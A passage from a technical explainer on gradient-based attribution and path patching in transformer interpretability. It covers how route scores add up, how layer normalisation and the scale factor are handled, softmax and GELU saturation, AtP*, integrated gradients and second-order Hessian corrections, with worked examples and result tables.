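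The total doesn't show which routes matter most. Du and colleagues find the single strongest route by taking the maximum where backpropagation would add, which takes about the same amount of computation. In the example, that route is e → A → Y, with a score of 3. Negative slopes complicate this, because multiplying two numbers by a negative slope turns the larger one into the smaller. They mention a variant that avoids this problem by using absolute slopes. They applied the method to BERT, an older language model, on a task about matching verbs to their subjects. In the last attention layer, most of the gradient flowed through the keys of the subject tokens.

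Routes can also be added up in order of length. In *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*, Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025) start with the route that skips every block, then include routes through at most one block, at most two, and so on. In the example, the running totals are 1, 4.5 and 6. They used this method to speed up training and found that a handful of steps was enough for several kinds of model, including two 12-layer transformers. This suggests that Veit and colleagues' finding about short routes in image classifiers may extend to language models, although a gradient accurate enough for training can still be too rough for attribution.

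Researchers who want to name individual routes have to search selectively. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* extends routes backwards one step at a time, keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and merges them into a graph without counting shared sections twice. Dropping routes breaks the graph's sum identity, so the paper suggests adding error nodes to account for the dropped routes.

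*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) replaces slopes with exact changes by patching one whole route at a time. On IOI, its search found 97.5% of the nodes in the published circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On MIB's version of the task, it matched exact edge patching in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02. In Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.57, not much better than random edges, probably because the search covered too few of the larger model's routes. Replacing slopes also loses additivity, because exact route effects in a nonlinear model generally don't add up to the total change.

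### Double counting across layers

Unlike route scores, the scores of whole components need not add up to the true change. In the example, e scores 1 × 6 = 6, A scores 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and B scores 2 × 1 = 2. These add up to 12.5, more than twice the true change, because most routes count towards more than one score. The route e → Y counts once, the routes through A alone and B alone count twice each, and e → A → B → Y counts three times, so the total is 1 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 12.5.

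The scores of heads in the same layer add up, as Nanda notes, but those of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 don't. Heads in the same layer can't receive each other's output, so no path passes through more than one of them. Their scores sum to the score of the whole attention layer, which is still not the full change in the metric because other paths bypass the layer.

Every route crosses the complete residual stream at a given depth exactly once, so summing over the stream there counts each route once. In the example, the stream's change multiplied by its gradient is 1 × 6 before A, 4 × 1.5 after A and 6 × 1 after B, always 6. Similarly, *ADAG* (2026) states that when a language model's nonlinear parts are held fixed, activation times gradient, summed over the whole stream at any one layer, equals the logit. Adding the sums from two layers would give twice the logit.

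Every route also includes exactly one edge into the output. These edges score 1 for e, 3 for A and 2 for B, which again adds up to 6. Scoring these edges groups the routes by the last component they pass through, so a component gets no credit for its effects through later components.

*IG-Lens* (2026) uses a similar grouping to divide the probability of a token among layers. It applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at successive layers and credits each layer with the resulting change in probability. These contributions add up exactly because each layer's total is the difference between two successive probabilities, so the intermediate probabilities cancel. As with the direct path scores, a layer that mainly prepares information for later layers may get little credit.

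### The embedding as a start node

When two runs differ only in their prompts, every change in the model begins at a token embedding. The direct edge from that embedding to the output often has a score of zero because, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) points out, an embedding contributes directly only to the logits at its own position. In IOI, the changed name comes before the position where the model predicts the answer, so every path with a nonzero score must pass through at least one attention head.

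A linear approximation is also least justified at the embedding. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, and the model never receives anything halfway between "John" and "Mary". A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but the experiment swaps one token for another. For this reason, Nanda expected attribution at the embedding to work terribly.

The size of the change makes this worse. At the start of the model, the stream contains little besides the embedding, so the swap replaces most of the first layer's input at that position. As later components add their outputs, the same change may become a smaller part of the stream. The edge from the embedding to a late component may therefore be easier to estimate than the embedding's total effect, which includes routes through every layer.

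It isn't clear how much the gaps between tokens matter in themselves. EAP-IG-inputs computes gradients at points on the line between the two prompts' embeddings, where no real token lies, and it had the best average results on MIB. The gradients at these points must therefore be useful, at least for ranking edges.

The embedding is the one start node whose exact effect is already known. Replacing the embeddings at all changed positions turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so the effect is the difference between the two runs' metrics. Comparing this difference with the gradient estimate at the embedding tests the linear approximation over all routes at once, with no extra forward passes. The estimate includes the errors from every layer, so a poor match wouldn't mean that the scores of late edges are wrong.

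## Layer normalisation

Each component in GPT-2 reads a copy of the residual stream that layer normalisation has rescaled to a standard size. The scale factor depends on the whole stream, so each output written to the stream slightly changes how all the others are scaled when a later component reads them.

GPT-2 uses a version called LayerNorm. For a stream vector x with d entries:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

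Here μ is the mean of the entries, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors that the model learns in training. A simpler version, RMSNorm, leaves out the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/(|x|/√d)

RMSNorm is common in open-weight models such as Qwen3, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are nearly equivalent for attribution, because software can merge the mean subtraction, gain and bias into neighbouring weight matrices without changing the model's output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to a centred vector, and that the centring is unnecessary if every component writes vectors whose entries average to zero.

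The one remaining nonlinear step is dividing the stream by its own length. GPT-2 small does this in 25 places, twice in each block and once before the unembedding.

A two-dimensional stream v = (3, 4) has length 5, so a component reading the stream receives (0.6, 0.8), ignoring the constant √d. If another component adds 1 to the first coordinate, the stream becomes (4, 4) and the reading component receives about (0.707, 0.707). The second coordinate it receives has dropped by more than a tenth, although the addition changed only the first coordinate of the stream.

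### Pre-norm and post-norm

GPT-2 and most current language models are pre-norm, which means that normalisation acts only on the copy that a component reads:

r′ = r + f(Norm(r))

The direct edge therefore stays intact up to the end node's own normalisation.

The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm, and so is BERT, in which Du and colleagues traced the strongest gradient routes. In these models normalisation sits on the residual connection:

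r′ = Norm(r + f(r))

If N is the derivative of the normalisation and J the Jacobian of f, the derivative of a post-norm step is N(I + J). Two steps give N₂(I + J₂)N₁(I + J₁), so the route around both blocks contributes N₂N₁ instead of I. This breaks Kaiming He and colleagues' condition that nothing may act on the stream after the addition. A change that bypasses the blocks in ten layers still passes through twenty normalisations, two per layer, and each scale factor depends on what the components in between wrote. One can still split a post-norm stream into separate contributions by holding every scale factor fixed, but each contribution is then multiplied by all the later factors.

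According to *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026), pre-norm models also train more stably. The paper mentions Peri-LN, a newer design that places normalisation around each attention or MLP layer. If a layer normalises its output before adding it to the stream, the identity route remains. However, all heads in an attention layer share that normalisation, so splitting the layer's output by head requires a fixed scale factor there too.

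### The derivative

Let f(v) = v/|v|. A small change δ alters the length |v| by v·δ/|v|, because to first order only the part of δ that points along v affects the length. The quotient rule then gives the change in f:

δ/|v| − v(v·δ)/|v|³ = (1/|v|)(I − vvᵀ/|v|²)δ

The matrix in brackets removes the part of δ along v, so a change in that direction has no effect on what the reader receives. The normalisation divides a small change perpendicular to v by |v|, as if the scale factor were constant. LayerNorm also removes any change that adds the same amount to every entry, because it subtracts the mean.

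The table compares the true output for v = (3, 4) with two linear estimates. One uses the exact derivative, and the other freezes the factor by always dividing by the original length of 5.

| Change added to (3, 4) | True output, factor recomputed | Exact derivative | Frozen factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| (−0.4, 0.3) | (0.517, 0.856) | (0.52, 0.86) | (0.52, 0.86) |
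| (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.728, 0.704) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| (−4, 3) | (−0.141, 0.990) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.2, 1.4) |

Adding (3, 4) doubles the stream's length without changing its direction, so the reader receives the same vector as before, but the frozen factor predicts a vector twice as long. Adding (−0.4, 0.3) is a small change at right angles to the stream, so the frozen factor and the derivative both give nearly the right result. Adding (1, 0) is partly along the stream and partly at right angles to it, and only the derivative captures most of the drop in the second coordinate.

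The last row shows that the estimates can be wrong even when the change is at right angles to the stream. The change (−4, 3) is as long as the stream, and both estimates are 41% too long. The error falls to about 12% for a change half as long as the stream and 0.5% for one a tenth as long.

### Three treatments of the scale factor

Path patching recomputes the normalisation factor because the end node normalises whatever stream it receives. It therefore measures how the end node would respond if the start node's output changed by the patched amount.

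The exact derivative, which ordinary backpropagation uses, measures only how the metric would respond to a very small change, including the effect of rescaling everything else in the stream.

Freezing the factor gives the share of the end node's actual input that came from the start node, at the scale the model used in that run. In the example, the two coordinates contribute (3, 0)/5 and (0, 4)/5, which add up to the true output of (0.6, 0.8). Contributions computed with the exact derivative would add up to zero, because rescaling the whole stream does not change the normalised output. Kanavalau and colleagues prove the same result at the end of the model, where the dot product of the stream entering the final normalisation and its gradient is zero for any differentiable loss.

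That zero is a problem for methods that attribute whole activations, but not for path scores, which use differences between two runs.

The frozen normalisation factor has to be computed from the whole residual stream. *Saliency-R1* (2026), a method for vision-language models, describes RMSNorm as linear and applies it to each visual token's contribution separately. This is valid only if the code divides every contribution by that same factor. For example, dividing (3, 0) and (0, 4) by their own lengths gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). Dividing both by the length of their sum, 5, gives the correct total of (0.6, 0.8).

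Freezing the scale factor is easy. The software can stop the gradient there or rerun the model using the factor's saved value. Both methods change the gradient but not the model's output.

### The case for freezing

Nanda's main argument for freezing the factor is that two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04. Most of the stream is unrelated to the behaviour under study, so a single component's change should usually be nearly orthogonal to the stream. This argument doesn't cover patches that replace the whole stream, where the estimate is poor.

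Nanda considers freezing principled only if the model doesn't use normalisation as part of its computation, and he left open whether models do.

*Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) provides some evidence by comparing the directions of gradients traced back along chosen paths with and without LayerNorm. The cosine similarity was 0.998 for predicting pronouns, and 0.999 both for political parties and for telling C from Python. These correspond to angles between about 2 and 4 degrees. The angle was largest for pronouns, perhaps because that path runs through more than one LayerNorm.

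They also prove that the expected angle is small if the gradient arriving from later in the model points in a random direction. For 768 dimensions, their upper bound is about 4 degrees. They acknowledge that real gradients may not point in random directions.

The similar gradient directions support freezing the normalisation factor, but they don't guarantee similar scores. At a single normalisation, apart from LayerNorm's centring, the exact and frozen gradients differ only along the stream. If a start node's change also points mainly along the stream, the exact derivative gives it a score near zero, while a frozen factor can give it a sizeable one. The argument for freezing therefore also depends on the start node's change being nearly at right angles to the stream. A component that mostly amplifies or cancels what is already in the stream won't meet this condition.

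Dunefsky and Cohan found that the size of the gradient is inversely proportional to the norm of the residual stream, which varies widely between layers. Ignoring normalisation would therefore distort comparisons between edges into different layers. Freezing the normalisation factor at its value from the forward pass avoids this.

Each token position also needs its own scaling factor. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the residual stream vector at the first token grows from about 500 to 3,600 at one early layer, which makes it close to ten times as long as the vectors at other positions.

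### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If a model can work without normalisation, that suggests it doesn't rely much on the changing scale factor. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing σ with a constant, its average over a few prompts. Replacing σ in every LayerNorm at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing it in one LayerNorm at a time, with some fine-tuning after each step, worked.

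Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL:

1. Fine-tune the unmodified model briefly on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data.
2. Replace σ before the first MLP with its current average, and fine-tune until the loss settles.
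3. Do the same for each of the other MLPs, then for the inputs to the queries and keys, and then for the inputs to the values.
4. Replace the final LayerNorm, which feeds the unembedding.

Throughout, an additional loss term penalised differences in the stream's σ between positions. An earlier version without this term worked on GPT-2 small but failed on larger models.

They mainly measured cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for mispredicting the next token. As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place. The table gives the losses on a filtered version of The Pile, a large text collection.

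| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Compared with the control, removing layer normalisation raises the loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models and less than 0.02 in the two larger ones. Further fine-tuning didn't close the gap. For scale, Heimersheim estimates that cutting GPT-2 small from 117 to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by about 0.05.

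The one severe failure was GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm on the unfiltered Pile, where its mean loss was 130, against 2.44 for the original. The median loss was nearly unchanged, so a very small number of sequences caused the increase. These sequences contained tokens, such as control characters, that don't occur in OpenWebText.

More recent experiments have had similar success. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisations from a GPT-2-sized model with modified attention and MLP layers, which raised the loss by only 0.009. The true increase may be larger, because the comparison model didn't get the extra fine-tuning. Kanavalau and colleagues removed normalisation gradually while training small models on children's stories. When they kept the final normalisation, the loss rose by only 0.7–1.5%.

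The final normalisation was harder to remove. Once the correct token has the highest logit, increasing the norm of the residual stream makes the model more confident and lowers the loss, so without a final normalisation the logits kept growing. An extra loss term that held the norm near a fixed value largely solved this.

Heimersheim takes the success of removing layer normalisation as evidence that freezing probably doesn't hide important behaviour. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from a retrained model and the original doesn't work with constant factors. Freezing for attribution is much milder, though, because every token keeps the factor from its own run and the output doesn't change.

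At least one known mechanism depends on the changing scale factor. The final MLP layer of GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but shift all logits by about the same amount. An equal shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. These neurons work by changing the length of the residual stream, which changes the factor by which the final normalisation scales all logits. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the loss in the original model but didn't change it in the model without LayerNorm.

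If the factor were frozen, such a neuron would appear to have almost no direct effect on a logit difference, although it can shrink or stretch that difference. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average prediction entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

### The error in direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) multiplies a component's output by the unembedding, with the final scale factor frozen. When researchers apply it to a whole output c instead of a difference between runs, it estimates how much the logit would fall if they removed c. The true direct effect (DE) requires recomputing the factor. Let r be the final stream, w the unembedding vector for one token, and σ and σ′ the scale factors before and after removing c. Ignoring biases:

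DLA = c·w/σ

DE = r·w/σ − (r − c)·w/σ′

Subtracting the first from the second gives the error:

DE − DLA = (r − c)·w × (1/σ − 1/σ′)

The error is the rest of the stream's contribution multiplied by the change in the factor. A tiny change in the factor can matter because the rest of the stream usually contributes far more to the logit than a single head does. Suppose a head contributes 0.2, everything else contributes 20, and removing the head lowers σ by 1%. The contribution of everything else then grows by about 0.2, which offsets the loss of the head. The true direct effect is therefore close to zero, but DLA gives 0.2. Normalisation compensates for lost components in this way, which is one cause of the self-repair discussed later.

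Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. DLA's average error was 49% of the size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In the fine-tuned control, the error was 58%. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero because σ and σ′ are then the same constant.

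An error this large is a strong reason not to treat DLA values as exact, but it may overstate the problem for path scores on tasks like IOI. A logit difference cancels whatever the stream contributes equally to both names, so a change in the factor has less to act on. Path scoring also replaces a component's output with its value on a similar prompt, which probably changes σ less than deleting the output does. The comparison did not test logit differences or this kind of replacement.

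### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues also tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate. On 480 IOI prompts, they patched the residual stream before each block at each position and compared the gradient estimates with exact activation patching. They expected an improvement because Nanda had blamed LayerNorm for much of the error in such patches.

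Baroni and colleagues found no improvement. The fall in total error at each layer, relative to the fine-tuned control, averaged −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the errors were about the same in both models. They conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit the method. The remaining candidates are the softmax that produces attention patterns, the multiplication of those patterns by the values, and the MLP activation functions. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities plays no part, because the metric is a logit difference.

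The experiment is limited as evidence about path scores because it replaced the whole stream at a position, a much larger change than patching one edge. Also, without LayerNorm, attention and MLP layers may receive inputs that vary more in size, so larger errors in those layers could have cancelled out a real gain from removing LayerNorm. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that better handling of normalisation alone would fix a poor estimate on IOI.

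## Saturation, large changes and cancellation

A path score replaces the softmax in the attention heads and the activation functions in the MLPs with their slopes, measured in a single run. This approximation is accurate for a small change on a gently curved function, but inaccurate for a large change or a function that is nearly flat at the starting point.

### Flat regions

An attention weight depends on the scores of all the keys. If we hold the other scores fixed, the weight on a key with score s is

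p = eˢ/(eˢ + C) = σ(s − log C)

Here C is the sum of the exponentials of the other scores, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the weight p is one half and approaches zero at both ends. Kramár and colleagues identify these flat ends, where the softmax saturates, as a common reason attribution patching misses important queries and keys.

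Suppose s − log C is −6 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run. The head's attention weight on this token then rises from 0.002 to 0.998. The slope in the corrupted run is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a rise of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. Noising doesn't help, because it uses the slope in the clean run, which is just as small.

If the curve is flat at only one end, the estimate depends on the direction of patching. With a clean value of 0 instead of 6, the true rise is about 0.5. The denoising estimate is a rise of 0.015, and the noising estimate is a fall of 1.5, which is impossible for a weight between 0 and 1.

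GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, is a smooth version of ReLU. Its output is nearly flat at zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. If a neuron's input rises from −3 to 2, its output rises by 1.96. The slope at −3 is −0.012, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.06, which has the wrong sign. If the input instead falls from 2 to −3, the slope at 2 predicts a fall of 5.4, but the output falls by only 1.96.

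A single edge usually carries only part of such a change. If ten edges each raise the attention score by 1.2, exact path patching of one edge in the corrupted run raises the attention weight by 0.006, and the gradient predicts 0.003. The gradient is off by only a factor of two, but the ten exact effects add up to 0.06, while patching all ten edges together raises the weight by 0.995. The gap comes from an interaction between the edges, which exact patching of single edges can't detect either.

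### The size of the change

A Taylor series shows how the error depends on the size of the change. If δ is the change in the patched activation and g is the gradient of the metric there, the true effect is

ΔY = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ + …

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. The linear estimate keeps only the first term. Doubling δ doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so the relative error roughly doubles, as long as the later terms are small.

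In his first tests, Nanda compared attribution patching's estimates with exact activation patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were decent for the outputs of attention heads but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP, which he regards as an extended embedding. He argued that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails too. Saturated attention is an exception, because exact patching of the query would measure the query's full effect.

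The table shows the median relative error of the linear estimate for different kinds of activation, as reported by Zhang and Wang (2026) in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They mostly used factual prompts in which they replaced one token with a random one, and their metric was the log-probability of the correct next token.

| Patched activation | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 5.1% | 4.1% |
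| MLP neuron, after the activation function | not given | 4.3% |
| MLP neuron, before the activation function | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 42.1% | 45.4% |

The two neuron rows describe the same intervention, because replacing a neuron's input has the same effect as replacing the output that the activation function computes from it. The rows differ only in whether the linear estimate has to approximate that function, and doing so raises the error from about 4% to 35%.

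The median error is low for attention heads, but the heads with the largest effects have larger errors. On IOI, the average error for the top five heads was 18% of the range of true effects in GPT-2 small and 22% in Pythia-410M.

Dividing an activation into smaller pieces should make each estimate more accurate. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting an activation as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Zhang and Wang applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layers 5 and 9, and estimated the effects on IOI of about 2,500 features at each layer. The linear estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. However, a few features with large effects can dominate a correlation, so the estimates for features with small effects may still have large relative errors.

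### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues developed a variant of attribution patching called AtP\*, which makes two changes to the original method. The first deals with saturated attention by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, in the noising direction, the procedure is:

1. Save the query from the corrupted run, and the keys and attention weights from the clean run.
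2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax.
3. Subtract the clean attention weights from the result.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights, and sum.

In the attention example, step 4 would use the full change of 0.995 instead of the predicted 0.03.

Keys take more work because each key affects the attention weights of every later query. Recomputing the whole softmax for each pair would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the sigmoid. If a new key changes the score by Δs, its weight changes from p to

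p′ = σ(log(p/(1 − p)) + Δs)

The other weights keep their proportions to each other, so each is multiplied by (1 − p′)/(1 − p). Rescaling them this way reduces the computation so that it grows with the square of the prompt length, as in ordinary attention. Correcting every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

The same correction works for edges. The start node's change passes through the head's query or key matrix, and the softmax then gives the resulting change in the attention weights. The correction adds more computation here because each edge needs its own softmax. On a 15-token prompt, edges into queries and keys take eight times as many multiplications as plain path scores. At 1,000 tokens the factor would be about 500, but reordering the multiplications reduces it to about 106 in GPT-2 small.

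For an edge into an MLP, the correction carries the start node's change linearly to each neuron's input, recomputes the activation function, and applies the gradient at the neuron's output. This adds no computation if every neuron is its own node, but if the whole MLP is one node, each edge requires a separate calculation for every neuron in it.

Kramár and colleagues calculated how much computation the correction needs but didn't test the accuracy of the corrected edge scores. The correction also removes the guarantee that the scores add up to the end node's total, because each corrected score is a nonlinear function of its own start node's change. In the earlier example, each of the ten edges would get a corrected change in attention weight of 0.006, which matches the exact single patch, but the ten changes add up to only 0.06.

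### Opposing effects

An estimate can also fail when every slope is nearly right, if large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\*'s second change, GradDrop, is designed to detect components affected by this cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every route through the layer and leaves the other routes unchanged. If a removed route was cancelling the direct effect, the score's magnitude rises sharply. GradDrop sums the absolute values of the scores from these passes and divides by the number of layers minus one.

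Suppose the component is in the first layer of a six-layer model and its indirect effect runs only through layer 4. Dropping layer 4 gives a score of 10. Dropping layer 1 removes the component's own output, so the score is zero. Dropping any one of the other four layers gives 0.1. The sum is 10.4, and dividing by 5 gives 2.08. This is twice the true effect, but the component no longer looks unimportant.

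GradDrop needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation. Most components affect the output through only a few layers, so dropping the gradient through most layers leaves their scores unchanged.

Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving GradDrop out when scoring edges, because the opposing routes after an edge's end node already have separate scores on the edges that leave that node. But cancellation between these routes can still bring the score of an edge into the node close to zero, so a researcher who traces a circuit backwards by its highest-scoring edges may miss that edge.

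A component's effects can also cancel across prompts when it raises the metric on one prompt and lowers it on another. Kramár and colleagues found this often on IOI, so they take the absolute value of the effect for each prompt pair before averaging, as in EAP.

### AtP\* on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on four Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, comparing its estimates with exact activation patches in the noising direction. The nodes were each head's queries, keys, values and output in some tests and individual MLP neurons in others, with separate nodes for each token position. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

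One way to evaluate the estimates is to count the forward passes needed to find the most important nodes. The experimenter ranks the nodes by estimate and patches them exactly, one at a time from the top, until all the most important ones have been found. A single false negative can add thousands of passes because the node is so far down the list.

In one test, Pythia-12B had to name the country a city is in, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys low. For many of these nodes, exact patching greatly changed an attention weight, as expected if saturation were the cause. Recomputing the softmax fixed most of the misses among attention nodes. GradDrop helped less with those nodes but greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons.

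To check whether cancellation was the cause, they divided the direct effect of each of these neurons by its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The three worst misses had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. With a ratio of 12.2, an error of less than 10% in the indirect effect is enough to reduce the estimate to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel, but two indirect routes may have cancelled each other instead.

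Plain attribution patching outperformed all the methods that don't use gradients, such as patching random groups of nodes, and AtP\* improved on it further. The estimates were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text snippets, where the two runs presumably differ much more. This test depends only on how the nodes are ranked, so large errors in the estimated size of their effects may not matter much.

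Kramár and colleagues found GradDrop less useful when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the particular prompt pair. They therefore recommend the full AtP\* for single prompt pairs. For many prompts, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

The AtP\* paper does not measure the size of the errors or count false positives. It also reports that AtP\* did notably worse on IOI when tested against denoising patches, and it has no satisfactory explanation for this. AtP\*'s success in the noising direction may therefore not carry over to path scores that use gradients from the corrupted run.

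No gradient method can guarantee that it has found every node with a large effect, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They set aside the nodes with the highest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining node, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. They then use a significance test to get an upper bound on the largest effect still missing. The check assumes that effects within a subset roughly add up, which can be false when nodes interact.

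### Averaging the gradient

Integrated gradients takes slopes at many points instead of one. It moves the activation from its starting value a to a + δ in small steps, computes the gradient g(t) at each point a + tδ, and averages:

ΔY = δ · ∫₀¹ g(t) dt

For a single activation with the rest of the input fixed, this is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A computer can only average over a limited number of points, but a few are often enough. In the attention example, dividing the line into five equal segments and averaging the slopes at their midpoints gives an estimate of 1.005, close to the true change of 0.995. Using only the slope at the starting point gave 0.03.

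This version takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own line. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head require 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang put this at about 25 GPU-days for one task. Exact activation patching needs only 1,024 forward passes for the same heads, so this version saves no time. It mainly serves as a benchmark for other estimates.

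EAP-IG reduces the compute needed for averaging by handling all edges together. One version moves the outputs of all start nodes together from their values in one run to their values in the other. EAP-IG-inputs moves only the embeddings this way, and the model computes the later activations from them. In both versions, one forward and backward pass per step provides gradients for every edge. On GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang measured 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG-inputs and 1.6 seconds for plain EAP on 100 examples.

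EAP-IG computes an edge's gradient from runs in which all the other edges have partly changed too, so the edge's score includes some of their joint effect. If all ten edges in the attention example move together, the averaged slope gives each one about 0.1, which adds up to the full change of 0.995. Exact path patching gives each edge 0.006. EAP-IG therefore no longer estimates the effect of patching one edge alone, and is not simply a more accurate version of EAP. Its scores could suit circuit discovery better, since testing a circuit means replacing thousands of edges at once.

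A compromise that needs less compute is to take a single gradient halfway between the two runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that for a patch of the whole residual stream at one position, this midpoint gradient leaves only a third-order error, compared with a second-order error for a gradient at the starting point. If the patch covers only part of the stream but the gradient still comes from the midpoint of the whole change, a second-order error remains, which depends on how that part interacts with the rest.

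The midpoint is also a poor choice if the function is steep there and flat on both sides. In the attention example, the slope at the midpoint is 0.25, which gives an estimate of 3, three times the true change. Third-order errors are small only if the change is small enough.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang correct the linear estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ. The software can compute this term without building the full Hessian H, which would be enormous. It computes the gradient g, takes the dot product g · δ, and differentiates the result to get the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ. It then takes the dot product of Hδ with δ and halves it to get the correction.

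They also use this term as a warning sign. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the linear estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · g|

A score near zero means that curvature hardly matters, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In a test on Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score worked much better without the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects.

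In the attention example, R is about 6, so the score correctly indicates a problem, but the correction only raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.21. For the GELU neuron, the correction makes the estimate worse, moving it from −0.06 to −0.45 when the true change is 1.96. The curvature at the starting point predicts distant parts of the function no better than the slope does.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang therefore divide δ into several equal steps and apply the correction at each step. The error bound falls with the square of the number of steps. With five steps, the estimates are 0.991 for the attention weight and 1.97 for the neuron, both close to the true values.

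For a typical attention head, a single step reduced the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M, from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The next table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five heads with the largest true effects in each model.

| Model and task | Linear estimate | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
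|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

On IOI in Pythia-410M, using only one step more than doubled the error, much as in the GELU example. Using five steps worked about as well as integrated gradients throughout.

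Integrated gradients should converge to the exact effect of each head, yet its error on the factual tasks was still 64% on Pythia-410M. On IOI in the same model, its error was 18.5% with 35 points, no lower than with ten. Curvature alone doesn't explain these errors, and the experiment may estimate a different effect from the one it measures.

The correction can change a circuit in GPT-2 small. On IOI, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.77, but the linear estimate is 0.17, which ranks it 27th. One HVP step raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate token head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a previous token head in their published circuit. That role may explain why the linear estimate is too low, because previous token heads act through the keys of the induction heads, so their effect has to pass through a softmax.

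#### Where the error comes from

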